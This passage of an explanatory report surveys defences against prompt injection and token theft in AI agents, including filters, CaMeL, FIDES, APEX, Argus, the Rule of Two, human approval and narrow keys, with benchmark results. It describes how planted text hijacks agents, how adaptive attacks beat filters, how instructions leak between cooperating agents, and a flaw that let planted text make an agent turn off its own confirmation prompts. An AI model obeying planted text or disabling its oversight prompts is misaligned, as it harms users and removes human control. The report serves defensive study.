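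Suppose Pennick handles twenty refunds a week, and each takes the clerk and the bookkeeper ten minutes between them. An agent that finds the order, checks the policy and fills in the form might save eight of those minutes, or 160 minutes a week. The bookkeeper would spend the other two looking at the order and the original email before making the payment. If the agent can't send anything or load images, it has no theft or payment paths, although a false claim could still mislead the bookkeeper. Letting it send the money as well would save another 40 minutes a week.

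A marketplace with 2,000 refunds a day would reach a different answer, because checking each one for two minutes would take about 67 hours a day, the work of eight people. Alibaba's agent, too, saved time only in the chats that no person joined. A large firm therefore has a real reason to want the permission that a tile wholesaler can do without, but its agent can also reach far more money.

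## Defences and how well they have been tested

A firm that wants to give its agent permission to complete refunds, not just prepare them, has to make that permission safer. Text planted by an attacker can do harm only if the model follows it, the agent's software allows the resulting action, and nobody intervenes. A defence can stop the attack at any of these points. These defences don't hinder a thief with a stolen token, because the thief bypasses the model, so firms also need limits on the token itself.

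Most defences also stop some legitimate work, so the more useful tests report both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes.

### Models and filters that resist planted text

AI companies train models to ignore instructions in emails and web pages, and firms can add a filter that screens text before the agent reads it. Both are easy to adopt because neither changes the agent's permissions. Filters often perform very well in their makers' own tests. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that a filter using a language model to find and delete planted instructions cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 54.53% to zero.

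Attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten published filters. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with AgentDojo's standard attack and then with attacks adapted to each defence. These are the results for three filters protecting an agent on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model:

| Filter | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
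| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so the filters still helped. But agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard and ProtectAI, because these filters removed text the agents needed.

With PIGuard in place, the success rate of adapted attacks also depended on how specific the user's request was. Attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when it left the action open, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". Pennick's standing instruction to deal with incoming email is just as open.

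A single benchmark can make a defence look better than it is. *APEX* (2026) reports that Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, let through 0.16% of AgentDojo's attacks. In a benchmark where attackers control some of the agent's tools, Spotlighting let through 51.13%, not much better than the 59.80% with no defence.

Choosing a different model may help more than adding a filter. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) attacked undefended agents that run commands on a computer. They ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if any run succeeded. The attacks succeeded in 97.3% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 and 8.1% against Claude Opus 4.7, although both models completed nearly all the ordinary tasks. Choosing a more resistant model takes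 little work, but a firm has to test resistance again whenever it changes models.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL assumes that planted text will sometimes fool a model, and gives the model that reads such text no power to act. It extends a design Willison proposed in 2023 (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). In that design, a privileged model sees the user's request and plans the work, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools.

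The DeepMind researchers found a gap in this design. If a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, planted text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the agent, following its plan, then sends the document there. CaMeL closes the gap by recording where each piece of information came from and checking that origin against rules before every action.

Suppose Pennick's bookkeeper tells the agent to pay the invoice that Azul Norte emailed this morning:

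1. The privileged model, which has not seen the email, turns the request into a short program: fetch the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. CaMeL's software fetches the email and marks its contents as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts the amount and the account number. Both keep the untrusted mark because they came from the email.
4. Before paying, the software checks Pennick's rules. One might say that money can go only to accounts the bookkeeper has verified by phone. If the account number in the email is not among them, the software asks the bookkeeper.

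If the email also contains an instruction to export the customer database, it has no effect because the program has no step for that. A false account number reaches the rule, which blocks it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL blocks. But an inflated amount would get through unless Pennick had another rule that compared it with the order.

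*APEX* retested CaMeL on AgentDojo with the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model. The attack success rate fell from 17.01% to 1.11%, and the number of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86 to 74 out of 97 (88.66% to 76.29%). Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

Kashyap and colleagues got a much worse result with GPT-5.1. CaMeL stopped the attack in only 54.8% of their 126 scenarios, and the agent completed 77.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 98.4%. In 15 of the scenarios, the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. Even if CaMeL failed in all 15, they would account for only about a quarter of its failures. Many of the other failures probably happened because these agents ran free-form commands, while CaMeL checks calls to defined tools.

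In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) list three obstacles for firms: CaMeL trusts the user's request, running two models adds performance overhead, and CaMeL doesn't protect against side channels, such as the timing of an agent's actions, from which an outsider might infer private data. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters.

Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that makes users think about security policies. Pennick has no security staff, so it would depend on its supplier for sensible rules.

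### When protected agents talk to each other

Giving every agent its own CaMeL does not fully protect a team of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team in which a coordinator got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary on Slack. Planted text in the database could not change the plans of the database agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator copied the summary, including the planted text, into its message to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

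An extended version of CaMeL splits each message between agents in two. One part contains instructions and may not include anything that came from a tool. The other contains data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. The test used a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinator divides the work among specialist agents. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with the extended version.

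Most of that improvement was in older models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed.

The loss of useful work appears to shrink as models improve. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The extension lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

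### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES lets an agent read outside text, but then restricts what the agent can do. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. The trust label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The secrecy label lists who may read the data. Only people who may read both sources may read information that combines them:

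readers(A and B) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B).

Before each tool call, FIDES uses ordinary code to check the labels against the firm's rules. Surbatovich and colleagues had used the same two ideas to assess linked apps, but FIDES applies them while the agent is running.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. A reply based on both emails can go only to people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco on its own. The same check would have kept Pennick's bank balance out of the team chat, because the freelance fitters weren't allowed to see the balance.

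An agent that has read untrusted text loses permission for many actions, so FIDES helps it avoid reading such text. The agent can pass an email on without opening it, or have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about it. If the question is whether the email asks for a meeting, the answer can only be yes or no. That leaves almost no room for planted instructions, though an attacker could still make the answer wrong.

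On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 by hiding untrusted text, and to zero when it also enforced the rules. The rules cost a lot of completed work:

| Simulated setting | Tasks completed by an ordinary agent | Tasks completed with FIDES and its rules | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
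| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The losses were largest in banking and Slack, where the agent more often had to read something before it could decide what to do. Pennick's agent has to do the same with customer emails, since one customer wants a refund and the next wants replacement tiles. Better models reduce these losses too. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent following the same rules when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used the reasoning model o1.

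On May 20, 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its developer kit, Agent Framework, as an experimental feature (Microsoft, 2026). GitHub's connector can now label public material as untrusted and private material as private, and GitHub's command-line agent has experimental support for FIDES checks. For most other connectors, developers still have to write labelling code and rules for each tool. A firm that buys a finished agent can ask whether it has such checks, but would find it very hard to add them itself.

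### Checks at the point of action

*APEX* checks every action an agent proposes against a contract before the agent can carry it out. The system writes the contract from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside text, and lists in it the permitted actions and where each detail may come from. It also places harmless markers in outside text, in positions the task has no reason to use. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the system blocks the action, because the agent must have used material that the user's request did not call for.

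In the paper's tests, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against *APEX*, and the agent completed 86.60% of ordinary tasks, compared with 88.66% without the defence. No attacks succeeded on four of the other five benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the fifth. On the benchmark where attackers control some of the tools, 13.77% of attacks got past CaMeL, whose designers assume that tools are trustworthy. When the researchers adapted the attacks on a subset of those cases, the success rate against CaMeL rose from 10.75% to 26.25%, while the rate against *APEX* stayed at zero.

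These are the best combined results for security and useful work described here, but the system's own designers produced them, using automated attacks. Even with no successful attacks in AgentDojo's 629 cases, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.5%. According to the paper, a contract cannot fully cover a request such as "execute the TODOs in this email", because the permitted actions are unknown until the agent reads the email. The contract also cannot prevent harm that the request itself permits, such as a refund for tiles that arrived intact.

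Argus, built by Kashyap and colleagues, checks actions at a lower level, inside the Linux operating system, where it watches the files, programs and network connections that an agent opens. When an action doesn't fit the user's task, Argus blocks only that action and lets the agent try another way. Across four models, it lowered the average attack success rate from 54.5% to 25.9%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only 0.7 percentage points. With GPT-5.1, it stopped slightly more attacks than CaMeL, and the agent completed far more tasks.

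Argus was much weaker when an attack looked like normal work. For three of the models, it stopped only 20% to 46.7% of attacks that came through files, web pages or search results. With GLM-5.2, it also raised an alert in 27.9% of harmless runs. Argus suits agents that run programs on the firm's own machines. If Pennick's agent refunded the wrong person through its usual payment service, Argus would probably detect only a normal connection to that service.

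### Removing one part of the combination

Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, requires no new software. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers agents that can change records or make payments without sending any data out.

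The earlier count of theft paths shows what Pennick would give up by following this advice. If the agent can no longer share files, the number of paths falls from 16 to 2 × 4 × 1 = 8. If it also stops reading the contact form, the number falls to 1 × 4 × 1 = 4. The number reaches zero only if the agent can no longer send email either, which would leave the clerks to send every reply themselves.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), quoted by Willison, describes a similar trade-off, with designs that restrict agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Firms rarely need an agent that can do anything. An agent that only answers questions about delivery dates, for example, could be limited to read access to one table and a fixed form of reply.

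Firms can divide work among agents that each have only two of the properties, but the Slack test shows that the messages between these agents must not carry instructions. Firms can also restrict an outward channel instead of closing it. Microsoft recommends treating a displayed link to an unapproved website as a public channel.

*The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) tested a related control for agents that use a web browser. The system, built at eBay, looks for text that people cannot see and has a model check for manipulation. Ordinary code then allows requests only to approved sites and blocks changes when the user asked only for information. On 1,000 attack samples, the quick check in the browser missed 86.9% of attacks that relied on persuasive wording, but under 1% of all attacks got through the whole system. Without the defences, every attack succeeded, which suggests that the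 test measured the checks and not the model's own resistance.

A list of approved sites needs to be kept up to date, and data can still leak through a site that belongs on it. ForcedLeak sent data to an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted, and SearchLeak sent data through Bing, which Microsoft had good reason to approve.

### Asking a person

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common ways to involve a person. The agent can ask before every consequential action, show its work for review afterwards, or ask only when it detects a sign of risk, such as sensitive data or an action that can't be undone. Reviewing afterwards works for a change that a clerk can reverse, such as an edit to a customer's delivery notes, but it comes too late for a bank transfer or an email. Pennick should require approval for payments, new bank details, bulk exports and messages that share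 one customer's data with someone else.

Asking a person to approve every action makes each approval less careful. Microsoft argues that constant approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and removes the independence that makes agents useful. Experts also make mistakes when they are tired. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. If Pennick's agent sends sixty replies a day and a clerk spends twenty seconds approving each, the approvals take only twenty minutes, but the clerk will probably stop reading closely long before the last one.

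Labels can reduce the number of questions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the approvals that different agents needed on AgentDojo. Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and knows the rules in advance, so it can plan around them. These are the results with the model o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
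|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent, with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

FIDES saves work compared with an agent that asks for approval before every consequential action. Earlier tests compared it with an agent that never asked anyone, but a careful firm would not let such an agent make payments.

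Kolluri and colleagues assumed, without testing people, that a reviewer would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. Their figures therefore show how often an agent would interrupt a reviewer, but don't show how well the reviewer would decide.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If a trusted colleague sends a list of ten jobs, the user can then approve once instead of ten times. But if the email contains hidden text, vouching for the email gives that text the same trust. The researchers recommend that approval screens show where the data came from.

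A firm should keep the settings for confirmation prompts where the agent cannot change them. Kashyap and colleagues cite a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode (CVE-2025-53773) through which planted text could get the agent to turn off its own confirmation prompts and then run the attacker's command.

### Narrower and shorter-lived keys

CaMeL, FIDES, the Rule of Two and human approval address planted text. Stolen tokens need controls at the service that accepts them.

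The defence with the best evidence is accepting connections only from a list of approved network addresses, which protected Okta from the Drift attackers. It doesn't prevent the agent from completing tasks in normal operation, but if a vendor moves its servers without telling customers, the agent stops working until somebody updates the list.

Short credential lifetimes would have helped less reliably. At Cloudflare, five days passed between the thieves' login and the export, so a credential that expired after an hour would have locked them out unless they could renew it. But a thief who knew what to look for could have finished within the hour. A firm that shortens the life of its access tokens also has to protect its refresh tokens, because a thief who has both can keep renewing access.

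Some services can tie a token to a secret held by the program that received it, so a copied token doesn't work without that secret. This helps when a token leaks through a log or a support message. It helps less when an intruder controls the vendor's server and can use the secret there.

Giving each agent its own identity makes it easier to respond to a theft. If Pennick's agent shares a clerk's login, the firm cannot cut off the agent without locking out the clerk, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them exported a file. With separate identities, the owner can disable one agent and keep the others running. The firm must still limit what each agent's account can open.

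Requiring administrator consent can stop a risky connection before a token exists, and might have done so at Vercel. Central control of connections between apps, such as the Model Context Protocol extension for large firms, also gives a firm a list of approved connections and one place to revoke them. With that list, companies that had connected only their email to Drift could have found and cancelled the connection as soon as they heard of the breach.

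These controls take administrators' time, and a connection with fewer permissions can do fewer jobs. Narrow scopes are the only limit on tokens that also reduces the harm from planted text.

### What official guidance asks for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate, the US cyber agency CISA and their partners published on April 30, 2026, limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out Pennick's refund agent, at least for now. The paper's warnings about shared and long-lived keys and its firewall-log example also support giving each agent its own key and checking the rights of the person asking.

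The limit on tasks is stricter than most vendors' advice, but it fits the test results. CaMeL and FIDES give the strongest protection when a task's steps are known in advance and the rules are clear. Firms are still waiting for finished products that include these kinds of checks.

Microsoft notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among risks to language model applications. OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, begins with attackers redirecting an agent's goals, followed by the misuse of tools and the abuse of identities and privileges. A firm can use this list to check whether it has overlooked a kind of attack, but the list does not measure how well any defence works.

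The agencies' guidance and OWASP's lists do not bind private firms, but existing law still applies to what an agent does. A company covered by the European Union's data protection regulation must secure personal data in proportion to the risk, and must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. Those duties apply regardless of whether a person or an agent sent the data out. A regulator could treat published guidance as evidence of what a careful firm should have known.

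### Which defence works against which attack

The table separates planted instructions from false facts, such as an invented approval or a new bank account, because several defences stop only the instructions.

| Defence | Planted instructions | False facts | Stolen token | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and filters | Fewer succeed, but adaptive attackers still get through | Little protection | None | Filters can remove text the agent needs |
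| CaMeL | Cannot add steps to the plan | Stops those that a rule covers | None | Fewer completed tasks, and rules to maintain |
| FIDES | Cannot trigger actions that require trusted input | Stops those that a rule covers | None | Fewer completed tasks, or more approvals |
| Checks at the point of action | From partial to complete protection in tests | Stops details from sources the task does not permit | None | Little lost work in tests, but extra computing or setup |
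| Rule of Two and closed outward channels | Removes some or all paths | Can still mislead staff | None | Jobs the agent can no longer do |
| Human approval | Works if the reviewer notices | Works if the reviewer checks independently | None | Time and fatigue |
| Narrow scopes | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Fewer possible jobs |
| Address limits and short-lived or bound tokens | None | None | From partial to complete protection, depending on the theft | Administration |
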